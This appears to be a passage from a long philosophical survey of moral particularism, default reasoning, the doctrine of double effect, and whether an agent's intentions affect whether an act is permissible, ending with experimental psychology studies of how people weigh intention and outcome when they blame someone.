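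If we learn of the standing offer instead, δ₃ excludes δ₁, however strong δ₁ is. If the neighbour withdraws the offer, δ₄ excludes δ₃ and δ₁ applies again. If we then learn that the withdrawal note was meant for the nephew, we add a fifth default that excludes δ₄, and the offer stands again.

For Horty, a reason is the premise of a triggered default. In the emergency, the fact that Ana took the car without asking is still a reason against what she did, but it is defeated. Once the neighbour has made the offer, that fact is no longer a reason at all. The same four general rules therefore make one fact a reason in some cases and not in others, as holism requires. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) applies the logic to Dancy's argument from holism to extreme particularism. Thomason's (2012) review of the later book describes Horty's position as more moderate than Dancy's.

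In the offer case, we can no longer infer that it is wrong for Ana to take the car, but the logic does not establish that it is not wrong. To conclude that she may take it, we need a further rule that an act is permissible if nothing makes it wrong. People adopt this rule so readily that they rarely notice it. Holton's account treats the emergency and the offer alike, since each supplies a more specific principle with the opposite verdict, so it does not explain why Ana owes an explanation only in the emergency.

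Horty also questions Schroeder's suggestion that undercutting a reason just means reducing its weight to almost nothing. If exclusion meant falling below a threshold of strength, excluding one default would also exclude every weaker one. This seems right for mathematicians. If we decide that one is too unreliable to trust about a proof, we shouldn't trust a less reliable one either. But suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should now obey the captain, even though a captain has less authority than a major. The colonel's order removes the major's command from consideration without making it weaker than the captain's.

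The logic does not determine which defaults we should adopt or how we should rank them. We reached the verdict on the emergency partly by stipulating that δ₂ is stronger than δ₁. Horty allows us to derive rankings from further defaults, but those need justification too. Without a ranking, conflicting defaults can lead to two stable scenarios. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are by default pacifists and Republicans by default are not, he is a pacifist in one scenario and not in the other. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows in both scenarios, which here leaves the question open. Readers who learn that Ana had promised the neighbour never to touch the car, even in an emergency, may be in the same position.

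### Could anyone learn morality without a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who judges that breaking a promise was wrong, judges it right after learning that it was necessary to save a life, and judges it wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result. Non-moral information causes each change in judgement. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the acts we call right must share some pattern that can be described in non-moral terms, because otherwise nobody could learn the word "right". A child hears "right" and "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts and then applies the words to new ones. Without such a pattern, the examples would not guide the child in new cases.

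Nearly everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the claim that acts identical in every non-moral respect must also be morally identical. Supervenience guarantees exceptionless generalisations, but it isn't enough to answer the question, because each generalisation needs a complete description of an act and the world around it. Such descriptions would include countless irrelevant facts, and no child learns a word from descriptions that long.

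Particularists reply that people can use a concept consistently even if no one can state a rule for it in other terms. Cullity traces this reply to Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. On this view, a child learns to see which acts are similar in the way that matters for "right", and no one can describe that similarity without using moral words. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral concepts. Tsu defends it against Jackson, Pettit and Smith in *Shapelessness and predication*.

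The reply could make a modest claim or a bolder one. The modest claim is that a person can understand "right" without being able to describe the pattern of right acts in non-moral terms. This is plausible, but somebody might still discover such a description later. The bolder claim is that no such pattern exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that studying our concepts alone is unlikely to establish that claim. The reply may also prove too much, because if no rule fully explains how we use any concept, ethics is no different from the rest of thought.

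Holton answers the learning argument by again comparing morality to arithmetic. No finite set of axioms captures all the truths of arithmetic, yet children learn it and nobody thinks it arbitrary. So people can learn part of a subject even when no finite list captures all its truths. But children learn arithmetic largely through rules for counting and adding, and even experts cannot decide every arithmetical question. The comparison therefore supports particularists more if they claim only that people judge familiar kinds of case well. Some particularists accept that moral skill can fail in completely new circumstances.

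Defenders of defaults also have to explain how people learn them. Thomason asks how a learner could distinguish evidence against a default from an exception to it, and doubts that anyone has a good answer. Suppose a child sees Ana take the car without asking, and nobody objects. The child could conclude that taking a car without asking is fine, or that something she doesn't know about made it fine this time. If she always draws the second conclusion, nothing she sees will correct a mistaken rule.

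### Does "That's it" save principles or empty them?

"That's it" faces the same suspicion, since a principle may seem to rule nothing out if every failure can be explained by some further relevant fact. Holton replies that the premise is a substantive claim about which facts and principles bear on the case. It does not assume the verdict, and an opponent can refute it by producing another relevant fact or principle. Nor does it make every argument valid, since we still cannot deduce from the premises about killing that you should kill.

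A harder difficulty, which Holton credits to Timothy Williamson, is that false principles may count as true. One example is the principle that if something is a killing, and that's it, you *should* do it. A counterexample would be a killing that you shouldn't commit and for which "that's it" is true. But we can add an irrelevant truth to the correct principle, that you shouldn't kill, to get "if something is a killing, and grass is green, and that's it, you shouldn't do it". This version supersedes the false principle because it is more specific and gives the opposite verdict. "That's it" is then false whenever we use the false principle, so the principle never applies and has no counterexamples. By the usual logic of "if", it counts as true.

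Holton answers that the padded sentence is not a moral principle because principles contain no unnecessary conditions, though he admits that the details are not obvious. His answer seems right, but it relies on an independent way of telling that the greenness of grass is irrelevant to killing. The definition of "That's it" was meant to explain relevance through supersession, but we now need some grasp of relevance to decide what can supersede what.

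*Another Particularism* raises a more fundamental objection. It accepts that ethics involves hedged principles but denies that a principle can hedge itself by containing a "that's it" operator. On its view, practical reasoning ends when the reasoner settles on an act. This has some appeal, because judging that nothing else matters seems to be something the reasoner does with the principle. But the reasoner would still have to make that judgement if "that's it" were moved out of the principle.

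Holton distinguishes between using principles to discover what is right and using them to justify a verdict, and adding "That's it" helps more with justification. He concedes that principles have only a limited role in discovery, since we can never be sure which set to start from. But someone who accepts that taking a neighbour's car without asking is wrong, "and that's it", cannot clear Ana just by insisting that her case is different. They have to point to a relevant difference, such as the bleeding child or the standing offer, and not an irrelevant one, such as the red paint. Still, a reader of the one-sentence story cannot learn from the principle to ask about the child or the offer, and because the possible exceptions may be endless, the reader can never be certain that nothing relevant is missing.

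## Do an agent's reasons decide whether the act was right?

Most of the details that changed the verdict on Ana were facts about the child, the neighbour or the car. If only her reason for acting changes, readers will think better or worse of her, but philosophers disagree about whether the verdict on the act should change too.

The clergyman J. Llewelyn Davies raised this question against John Stuart Mill. He imagined a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant saves the man from drowning, but only in order to torture him more cruelly. Davies doubted that anyone should call this rescue morally right, and concluded that whether it is right to save a drowning man depends very much on the motive.

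Mill, in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, replied that Davies had confused motive, the feeling behind an act, with intention, which is what the agent wills to do. A kind rescuer intends only to bring the man ashore, but the tyrant also intends to torture him, so the tyrant's rescue is only the first step of an act far worse than letting him drown. The two men therefore do different things. If two rescuers both intend only to get the man out of the water, one from kindness and the other in hope of a reward, Mill would say that their acts are the same and equally right. Their motives still matter a great deal to what we think of each rescuer, especially if they reveal a lasting disposition to help or to harm.

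In the version where Ana wounds her child to get the car, Mill could condemn the injury and the drive as a single act, as he does in the tyrant's case. He would still have to say where one act ends and the next begins. If the tyrant is on deck holding a rope, it seems right to tell him to throw it and then to refrain from torturing anyone.

Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity, and who plans no further crime. The tyrant does what morality demands, but not for the reasons that demand it. Ross suggested calling the thing done an "act", which is right or wrong, and the doing of it from a motive an "action", which is morally good or bad.

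### The doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 permits an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

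1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

Many defenders add that the agent must try to keep the harm small. A harm is never permissible just because nobody intended it. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain, because the relief doesn't justify the death.

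The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) describes two who differ only in their intentions. Both are fighting a just war, and both drop the same bombs on a military facility beside a children's hospital, destroying the two buildings. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber aims to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrender, and he bombs the facility only because the explosion will demolish the hospital. The doctrine can permit the tactical bomber's act, but conditions 2 and 3 rule out the terror bomber's.

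The doctrine may also explain a pair of trolley cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. Diverting the trolley would still save the five if the person on the side track jumped clear, but pushing the man saves them only if the trolley hits him.

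Turning a switch and pushing a man are different acts, however, so this pair doesn't isolate the agent's reason as the bombers do. We can isolate it by comparing a well-meaning bystander who turns the switch with someone who turns it only because the man on the side track is his rival, and who doesn't care about the five. Both save the same five people, but double effect implies that the second is wrong to turn the switch.

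The pusher's intention is also unclear. He needs a heavy body on the track, and his plan would still work if the man got up with a few bruises. Perhaps he only foresees the death, in which case condition 2 doesn't rule out the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn's solution was to ask whether the agent harms the victims by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The push meets that description even if the pusher hopes the man will survive. But so does shoving a soldier onto a grenade to protect others, and according to the encyclopedia, a soldier who throws *himself* on the grenade uses his own body in the same way. Quinn thought such acts need a greater benefit to justify them, but not that they are all wrong.

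Judith Thomson's "loop" case is a more direct challenge. The side track now curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if it hits the one person and stops. His death has become part of the means of saving them. Thomson thought that a bystander may still turn the switch, because a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. McMahan asks us to suppose that, after turning the switch, the bystander has time to free the man. In the original case she would plainly have to free him, but in the loop case she needs him to stay where he is. McMahan thinks that refusing to free him would be no better than pushing him onto the track, so he doubts that she may turn the switch at all.

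### Thomson on acts and agents

Thomson's main objection to double effect concerns someone deciding whether to act. Suppose one of the pilots asks whether he may drop his bombs. A defender of the doctrine would apparently have to reply that it depends on what the pilot would intend. Thomson finds it absurd that a pilot should answer the question by "looking inward". She thinks he should consider the facility, the hospital and what is at stake in the war.

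Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, discusses Thomson's example of a doctor whose patient is dying in agony and asks for a fatal dose of morphine. Thomson argues that whether the doctor may give it depends on the patient's condition and wishes. If the doctor wants revenge on the patient, that matters morally, but it doesn't affect whether she may give the injection. Thomson claims more generally that whether an act is permissible is a separate question from whether the person who does it is good.

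McMahan replies that people who ask what they may do have usually not formed an intention yet, so they have none to examine. The terror bomber already has an intention, and he can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*. Thomson herself would agree that frightening the enemy does not justify killing children.

Thomson also describes Alfred, who wants his wife dead. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that "surely yes", he may give it to her, even though he would do so only in order to kill her. If he may not, it seems he must let her die. McMahan answers that Alfred may give her the cure, and must if doing so is little burden to him, but may not give it to her in order to kill her. What he may do depends on his options, not on which of them he is willing to take.

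One might object that Alfred has no good option, since he cannot aim to cure his wife with something he believes is poison. McMahan thinks the problem comes from Alfred's false belief, not his intention, because a loving husband who made the same mistake would face it too. Alfred may give her the substance given the facts, but not given what he believes.

In another of Thomson's examples, we discover that General Eisenhower is sending American troops onto the beaches of France to get many of them killed, not to liberate Europe. She argues that we have no reason to cancel the invasion if the plan is sound anyway. McMahan has a similar case in which a commander must choose between two pilots. One has the right aim but would probably be shot down or miss. The other is highly skilled, but his only aim in bombing the facility would be to destroy the hospital. McMahan thinks the skilled pilot would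 act impermissibly, but the commander may still send him because preventing wrongdoing matters much less than preventing harm. If he is right, the Eisenhower example shows only that an agent's bad intention gives other people little reason to interfere, and the act could still be wrong.

Frances Kamm defends Thomson's side by considering the victims. She argues that if the tactical bomber may kill the children, they have no right to be spared by the terror bomber just because his reason is bad. Nothing that happens to them gives them grounds to object to what he does.

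McMahan replies with a case in which an enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are allowed to refuse. Instead you shoot the man yourself, breaking your bones, to keep his organs fit for patients who need them. He would have died anyway, so your shooting him is no worse for him, yet it seems impermissible. Thomson and Kamm both accept that killing can be worse than letting die, so they already allow one fact about the agent to affect permissibility when the victim's fate is the same. This weakens Kamm's reason for dismissing intention, though it does not prove that intention matters.

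### Scanlon on permissibility and meaning

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) agrees with Thomson about double effect but does not think the main contrast is between acts and agents, because a good person with good motives can still make a morally bad decision. He distinguishes two questions about a decision. The deliberative question is whether a person may do something, and we answer it by weighing the considerations for and against. The critical question is whether the person took the right considerations into account when deciding. If I break a promise for selfish reasons, my selfishness is a fault in how I decided, but the act is normally wrong because I promised.

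Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that for Scanlon an agent's reasons belong to the *meaning* of an act. This meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to do the act for those reasons. For example, a mafioso who normally eats without paying may pay for a meal just to show off. He acts permissibly, although he shows his host no respect.

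Scanlon allows that intentions can affect permissibility indirectly, because they can help us predict what will happen. If I break a promise in order to hurt you, I may go on to hurt you in other ways. The same reasoning applies to Davies's tyrant, whose plan to torture the man is a reason to expect torture.

Intentions also matter when people rely on them. Suppose I pretend to care about a rich relative's health so that she will leave me money, and she is generous only because she thinks my concern is real. Exploiting her mistake would be wrong, but Scanlon derives this from a more basic requirement not to mislead people about our intentions or take advantage of their false beliefs about them.

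Scanlon still has to explain why terror bombing is wrong if tactical bombing is not. He argues that killing civilians in war is permissible only when the attack brings a military advantage, does no more harm than necessary and is proportionate. Killing civilians merely to spread fear brings no such advantage. But this doesn't distinguish between the pilots who bomb the same facility, since both attacks destroy it. McMahan adds that military advantage matters only because it serves a just cause, which terror could serve as well. He therefore thinks the difference must lie in how the killing contributes to the result. Scanlon could accept that, because how a killing contributes to victory is a fact about causes, not about the pilot's mind.

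Scanlon also argues that only options we can choose between can be permissible or impermissible, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. He imagines a woman who hates a man but saves him because his death would enrich her political rival. It is obviously permissible for her to save him. Since she cannot choose to be moved by his need, it must be permissible for her to save him for the reason she has.

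McMahan objects that her reason is unattractive but not wrongful. Someone who thinks intention matters can allow many acts done for unadmirable reasons, such as refraining from theft only to stay out of prison. McMahan also argues that Scanlon's assumption has an implausible implication. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger but sees no reason to, and would gain nothing from it. If he cannot choose to see her need as a reason, then he cannot choose to save her, and it would follow that he does nothing wrong by letting her die. This seems a strong objection unless Scanlon can explain how we can choose our acts but not our reasons for them.

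### Revised versions of double effect

McMahan thought in 2009 that double effect had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. Joshua Stuchlik, who defends it in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2022), says many still regard it with suspicion or open hostility, despite its important role in just war theory and international humanitarian law. Several defenders have changed what the doctrine claims.

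Wedgwood (2009), in *Degrees of Double Effect*, gives up absolute prohibitions. On his version, other things being equal, bringing about something bad is worse when the agent carries out an intention to do so than when the agent merely foresees it. An intended harm, such as a terror bomber's, may still be permissible if enough depends on it, although the intention counts against the act.

In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) argues that Thomson and others misunderstand how intention figures in the doctrine. He distinguishes between a type of act, such as bombing a facility, and a token, which is one person's performance of it on one occasion. This distinction allows a version of the doctrine in which permissibility depends on whether someone *could* perform that type of act with a good intention, whatever the actual agent intends. The pilot who asks for advice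 then doesn't need to examine his own intentions. But on this version, both pilots are permitted to bomb the same facility, and the terror bomber's aim affects only our view of him. Frugé (2018) objects that there is no reason to give possible good intentions priority over possible bad ones.

Holton questions whether we can hold the act fixed while varying the intention. A person can kill unintentionally, but it would be odd to say that someone unintentionally murdered, because an intention is part of what "murder" means. He thinks the same of stealing, defrauding and torturing. If the doctor kills her patient purely out of revenge, Holton argues, a prosecutor should charge her with murder for what she did, not for her character. This resembles Mill's answer to Davies, because in both accounts a different intention can make a different act. But Holton does not defend the traditional doctrine.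 He suspects that intention matters little to permissibility where we have no settled concept like murder to apply, as in euthanasia and war. Thomson and Scanlon mostly discuss cases of this kind.

Lillehammer notes that the standard examples compare harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and leave out harm as an end. He describes a bomber who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. Even someone who sees no moral difference between tactical and terror bombing may think this bomber acts impermissibly.

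### Can a motive make an act wrong?

Steven Sverdlik goes further than most defenders of double effect. According to Pendergraft's review, Sverdlik argues in *Motive and Rightness* (2011) that a difference in motive can make the same act permissible in one case and wrong in another. He defines a motive as the ultimate desire that explains an act or some feature of it. His main example is refusing to shake someone's hand, which is usually permissible but seems wrong if the motive is racism.

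Sverdlik explains this through consequences. A motive can affect how someone does a thing and how other people respond, which can make the results worse. This view is closer to Mill's than it first appears, because Mill said that a motive makes no moral difference *when it makes no difference in the act*. If racism makes the refusal colder or more insulting, Mill could agree that the act has changed.

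Sverdlik admits that the same explanation creates a difficulty. On this explanation, if the racist hides his motive perfectly, the refusal is not wrong, because nothing about it or its effects is different. Pendergraft finds this odd. In his own variation, he thinks refusing the handshake is still wrong when the man is mistaken about the other person's race, which suggests that the motive itself makes the refusal wrong, not the facts the motive responds to.

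Sverdlik also thinks that a motive can make an act obligatory. For example, if a woman would take a walk with a friend purely out of friendliness, and knows that he would appreciate this, she may be obliged to go. Pendergraft suspects that the obligation comes from the friendship. He thinks the obligation would disappear if she were wrong about their relationship, even though her motive was the same.

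### Lies, insincere promises and discrimination

Suppose the neighbour asks Ana whether her car left the garage last night, and Ana says it didn't, when in fact her brother took it. Ana is mistaken if she doesn't know this, but she is lying if she does know and wants to deceive the neighbour. Her words and the false belief they produce are the same in both cases, but nearly everyone would judge the two statements differently. Scanlon can explain the difference by the requirement not to mislead people. Thomson has more difficulty, because according to McMahan she thinks beliefs are as irrelevant to permissibility as intentions are. She could treat lying as a special case, as she does promising, where she accepts that a person's intentions may help determine whether they have made a promise.

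An insincere promise is a similar case. Ana promises her neighbour that she will return the car by six, but means to keep it for a week. If she had promised sincerely and then been stranded for a week by a landslide, the neighbour would have lost the car for just as long, but the promise would not have been wrong to make. The neighbour lent the car because of what she believed Ana intended, so Scanlon can say that the insincere promise was wrong because it misled her.

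In Davies's second example, a man betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend. Suppose the danger is just as real, but he betrays the trust out of spite. Thomson and Scanlon can say that the betrayal was permissible, because the danger was a reason for it whether or not he cared, and that he deserves blame for his spite.

Discrimination is harder for Scanlon to explain, because it need not mislead anyone. He says that racial discrimination expresses the insulting view that some people are inferior. For him, it is crucial how widely people share that view, because when many do, its victims lose access to important goods. Lillehammer objects that a single act can be wrong without any such pattern. For example, there may be nothing wrong with asking to see your papers, but it seems wrong if I ask only because I enjoy having power over you.

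Lillehammer also imagines telling your friends, in front of you and purely to humiliate you, that judges threw you out of a talent contest. The story is true and would have come out anyway. Scanlon might appeal to a rule against exploiting people's vulnerability, but Lillehammer thinks that once we know the humiliation was deliberate, we need no deeper explanation of why it was wrong. Scanlon's approach seems weakest here. If a tactless friend had told the same story expecting you to laugh, many people would forgive the mistake without thinking he had wronged you.

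The table shows whether the verdict on an act's permissibility changes when only the agent's reason changes. Some entries apply a view to a case that the view's author did not discuss.

| Change in the agent's reason | Mill | Double effect | Scanlon | Sverdlik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a drowning man to torture him, not from kindness | Becomes wrong | Becomes wrong | Changes only because torture is now likely | Can become wrong |
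| Saves him for a reward, not from kindness | No change | No change | No change | Normally no change |
| Bombs the facility to kill the children, not to destroy it | A different act, but with equally good results | Becomes wrong | No change | No change, as both pilots ultimately want victory |
| Refuses a handshake from racism, not shyness | No change unless the act differs | No change unless he aims to harm | Can become wrong as part of a wider pattern | Becomes wrong unless he hides the motive perfectly |
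| Promises without meaning to keep it, not sincerely | Becomes wrong | Becomes wrong | Becomes wrong because it misleads | Depends on the motive for the deceit |

Scanlon agrees with the doctrine of double effect about the promise but not about the bombing, because the neighbour relies on Ana's intention when handing over the keys, while the children in the hospital are not relying on the pilot's intention.

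## How do people weigh intention, knowledge and outcome?

Most people who judge stories in experiments disagree with Thomson, who thinks that neither a pilot's intentions nor his beliefs affect whether he may drop his bombs. In *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, Giffin and Lombrozo describe two people who light small fires of the same size, both of which spread to a neighbour's house. Annette lights hers in her backyard so that it will spread, while Blane lights his to burn some brush and it spreads by accident. Most of us blame Annette more.

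Both houses burn, so we can't use this pair to learn how much the outcome matters, or how people judge someone who tries to burn down a house and fails. To find out, experimenters have to vary the agent's mental state and the outcome separately.

### Sugar and poison

In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) wrote four versions of each story. ("Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for working out what other people believe and want.) Researchers often use this design with a story in which Grace spoons white powder into someone's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace believes it is either sugar or poison.

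| | It is sugar | It is poison |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | Neutral act | Accidental harm |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

Young and Waytz (2013) describe the attempted harm in more detail. Grace and a co-worker are touring a chemical factory, where a container of sugar is labelled "toxic". Grace believes the label, puts some of the powder in her co-worker's coffee and takes none herself. Participants then judge whether what she did was permissible or forbidden, or how much blame she deserves.

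Participants in the 2007 study condemned attempted harms even though nobody got hurt. According to Malle, people in several experiments of this kind ranked the four versions in the same order for both wrongness and blame. They judged the neutral act least harshly, then the accident, the attempt and, most harshly, the intentional harm. So people judge Grace more harshly for serving sugar she believes is poison than for poisoning someone by mistake. Tsoi (2018) likewise concludes that adults give more weight to what an agent believed than to what happened.

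The outcome still matters a good deal. *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms*, a later study with the same design, reports each factor's share of the variation in ratings after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. The share was 0.82 for intent and 0.72 for outcome. A harmful outcome raised condemnation more when the agent meant no harm than when the agent meant harm. This may partly reflect the limits of a rating scale, since someone who has tried to poison a colleague is already rated near the top.

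### Belief, desire and luck

Grace's story does not separate what she believes from what she wants. If she thinks the powder is poison and serves it anyway, we assume she wants to poison somebody. Cushman varied belief, desire and outcome independently. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only to weld. She either thinks the heat will reach the hand or thinks the weld is safe. The metal either burns her partner or does no harm because the partner happens to let go.

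That gives eight versions, which Cushman wrote for each of eight settings. He asked each group of 160 people a different question, which they answered on seven-point scales. The table shows the percentage of the variation in average ratings within a setting that each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was her behaviour? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
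| How much blame does she deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much should she be punished? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Outcome affects blame and punishment very differently from the other two judgements. These percentages depend on the stories as well as the people judging them. For example, outcome might have explained more if some versions had ended in a death.

Belief mattered more than desire for every question. Cushman finds this intuitive. He thinks I act wrongly if I serve a guest a cake that I believe is poisonous, even if I have nothing against the guest, but do nothing wrong if I merely hope it is poisonous without believing it at all. Thomson's Alfred, who gives his wife a cure that he takes for poison, both believes it will harm her and wants it to. Based on these results, most people would call his act wrong and probably impermissible. Thomson could reply that they are confusing their judgement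 of the act with their judgement of the man, and a survey cannot show that she is mistaken.

The effects of the three factors were also nearly additive. A burned hand raised blame by about the same amount whatever Jenny believed or wanted, and her beliefs and desires mattered just as much when her partner let go in time as when the hand burned. This surprised Cushman, because under the standard psychological theories nobody deserves blame without having caused some harm, so Jenny's beliefs and desires should have mattered only when the hand burned. Kagan's warning still applies, however, because the effects were nearly additive only for this set of stories and not in the later study of intent and outcome.

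Philosophers call it moral luck when two people act in the same way but we judge them differently because chance led to different outcomes. Cushman's example is Hal and Peter, who both drive home drunk on icy roads and lose control. Hal hits a tree, but Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to 15 years in prison. Cushman's results suggest that people would judge the two men's decisions to drive equally wrong but blame and punish Peter more.

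Later work has made this contrast less sharp. Malle reports that Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery (2019) compared lucky and unlucky agents and found modest differences in ratings of both wrongness and blame, and a smaller difference in ratings of permissibility. He also considers the effects of outcome generally weak.

Cushman explains his results with two mental processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's state of mind. Judgements of wrongness rely on the second process, while blame and punishment draw on both, which can conflict.

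A further experiment tested this idea. Jenny's partner again lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. People blamed and punished Jenny much less in this version than when nobody was hurt, though they rated her action as only slightly less wrong. The drop in blame and punishment is odd, because she tried just as hard to burn her partner and the partner ends up worse off. On Cushman's account, the burn makes people search for its cause, and this partly clears Jenny because she did not cause it. If nobody is hurt, there is no search, and people judge her by her intentions alone.

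Malle suggests that people blame a person for what happened. If so, there may be a simpler explanation. After reading about a burned hand, people may take the question about blame to be about the burn, and Jenny deserves no blame for that.

Research on children gives some support to the idea of two processes. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that intent affects whether children call someone "naughty" at a younger age than it affects how much punishment they recommend. According to Kupfer and colleagues, the first effect appears at about four or five, while the punishment children recommend still depends on outcomes until about seven. Young children often judge by outcomes even when they understand what the person intended, possibly because they think people should be more careful. Between about 60 and 90, adults again condemn accidents more harshly and assume more negligence.

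### The questions behind blame

In 2014 Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a model in which people judge blame by answering a series of questions. Suppose Ana's neighbour finds a long scratch on the borrowed car.

1. Did something happen that violates a norm? Damaging someone else's car does.
2. Did Ana cause it? If a falling branch made the scratch, there is nothing to blame her for.
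3. Did she do it intentionally? This depends on whether she wanted to scratch the car and believed that what she was doing would scratch it.
4. If she did, what were her reasons? She may have scraped the car along a wall on purpose, because the brakes had failed and a cyclist was in front of her. That would justify the scratch, whereas spite would make it worse.
5. If she did not, could she have prevented it, and should she have? She could have if she was able to foresee the scratch and to steer clear of the wall. She should have if she had a duty to take care, as people who borrow cars generally do.

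If Ana could and should have prevented the scratch, she may deserve substantial blame even though it was an accident.

Because the model branches, an added detail can affect blame on one branch and not on the other. Whether Ana had been looking at her phone matters if she scraped the wall by accident, but not if she steered into it out of spite. The model therefore predicts some of the variation that holists describe, but only in a fact's effect on blame, which may differ from its force as a reason for or against the act.

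Malle cites evidence that people usually seek information in the order his model proposes, and that they revise their blame when that information changes. People also blame someone more for wanting to do wrong than for thinking about it, and still more for intending it. Most of these findings come from Malle and his co-workers, so they are not an independent test of the model.

The model can explain why Jenny receives blame for a failed attempt, even though she has caused no injury. The attempt itself can count as the norm violation, and she certainly caused the attempt.

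In the psychologist Mark Alicke's model, people first react spontaneously to an event and then interpret its causes and the agent's mind in ways that support that reaction. In one of his experiments, people read about a driver who crashed while speeding home on a slick road. They thought him more reckless and more responsible for causing the crash if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

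Malle objects that such experiments seldom measure the early reaction. A reader who learns about the cocaine may infer much about the driver, such as how carefully he usually drives, and some of those inferences are reasonable. But Malle does not claim that people go through the questions impartially. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Monroe and Malle in which strong US partisans learned that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason. They reduced their blame less when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. They may have asked the same questions about everyone but demanded better excuses from their opponents.

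### Does the verdict change how we read the agent's mind?

In the model, people judge whether an act was intentional before they assign blame. An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) suggests that moral considerations can already influence the judgement of intentionality. Some participants read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

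Most people who read about the harm (82 per cent) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said that he helped it intentionally. Yet in both stories the chairman foresees the effect without aiming at it. The result is unusually robust, and it held up in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries.

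This result makes it harder to test the doctrine of double effect with vignettes. According to the doctrine, the tactical bomber does not intend the children's deaths, but many readers may still say that he killed them intentionally. Defenders of the doctrine can keep the narrower sense of "intention", but they cannot assume that participants in an experiment use the word the same way.

Researchers disagree about what causes the asymmetry:

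- *Blame distorts the answer.* People want to condemn the chairman, and calling the harm intentional supports the condemnation. This fits Alicke's model.
- *The concept itself is partly moral.* Knobe came to hold that moral considerations belong to our ordinary idea of acting intentionally, so people who give the asymmetrical answers are making no mistake.
- *"Not intentionally" sounds like an excuse.* Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people avoid the phrase because it would seem to let the chairman off.
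- *Costs differ from benefits.* Machery argued that we see the harm as a price the chairman knowingly pays for profit, while the help is a free extra. In his own example, a customer who just wants a large drink has to pay an extra dollar for it or gets a free commemorative cup with it. More people say that he intentionally paid the dollar than that he intentionally got the cup.
- *Breaking a norm differs from keeping one.* Holton proposed that a person violates a norm intentionally just by violating it knowingly, but complies with it intentionally only if the norm guides what they do. The chairman knows that he is violating a norm against harming the environment. When he helps, no such norm guides him.

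Only the first of these requires people to judge the chairman before deciding what he did intentionally. Machery's example involves nothing immoral, which suggests that blame cannot be the whole explanation. But his account has trouble with a harm that the agent would not regard as a cost, and the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. Holton's account avoids this problem because a norm can apply to someone who doesn't care about it. Knobe's result therefore shows that people's use of "intentionally" depends on whether an effect is good or bad, but not that they judge the agent first.

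*Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) discusses experiments in which people's moral judgements appear to affect what they regard as a cause. If moral judgements can influence how people judge both cause and intention, a correlation between those judgements and the moral one does not show which came first.

Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, tried to avoid this circularity by rewriting moral stories so that nothing moral was at stake. In one original story, Ed is driving five dying people to hospital with a cord hanging from his car. They will die if he slows down, so he drives on, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. In the companion story, Jack could slow down so that a falling climber can grab the cord, but he also drives on. In the rewritten versions, the driver is late for the theatre and the climber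 is a rock. Nobody condemns a person for dislodging a rock, so condemnation cannot explain a difference in how people read these versions.

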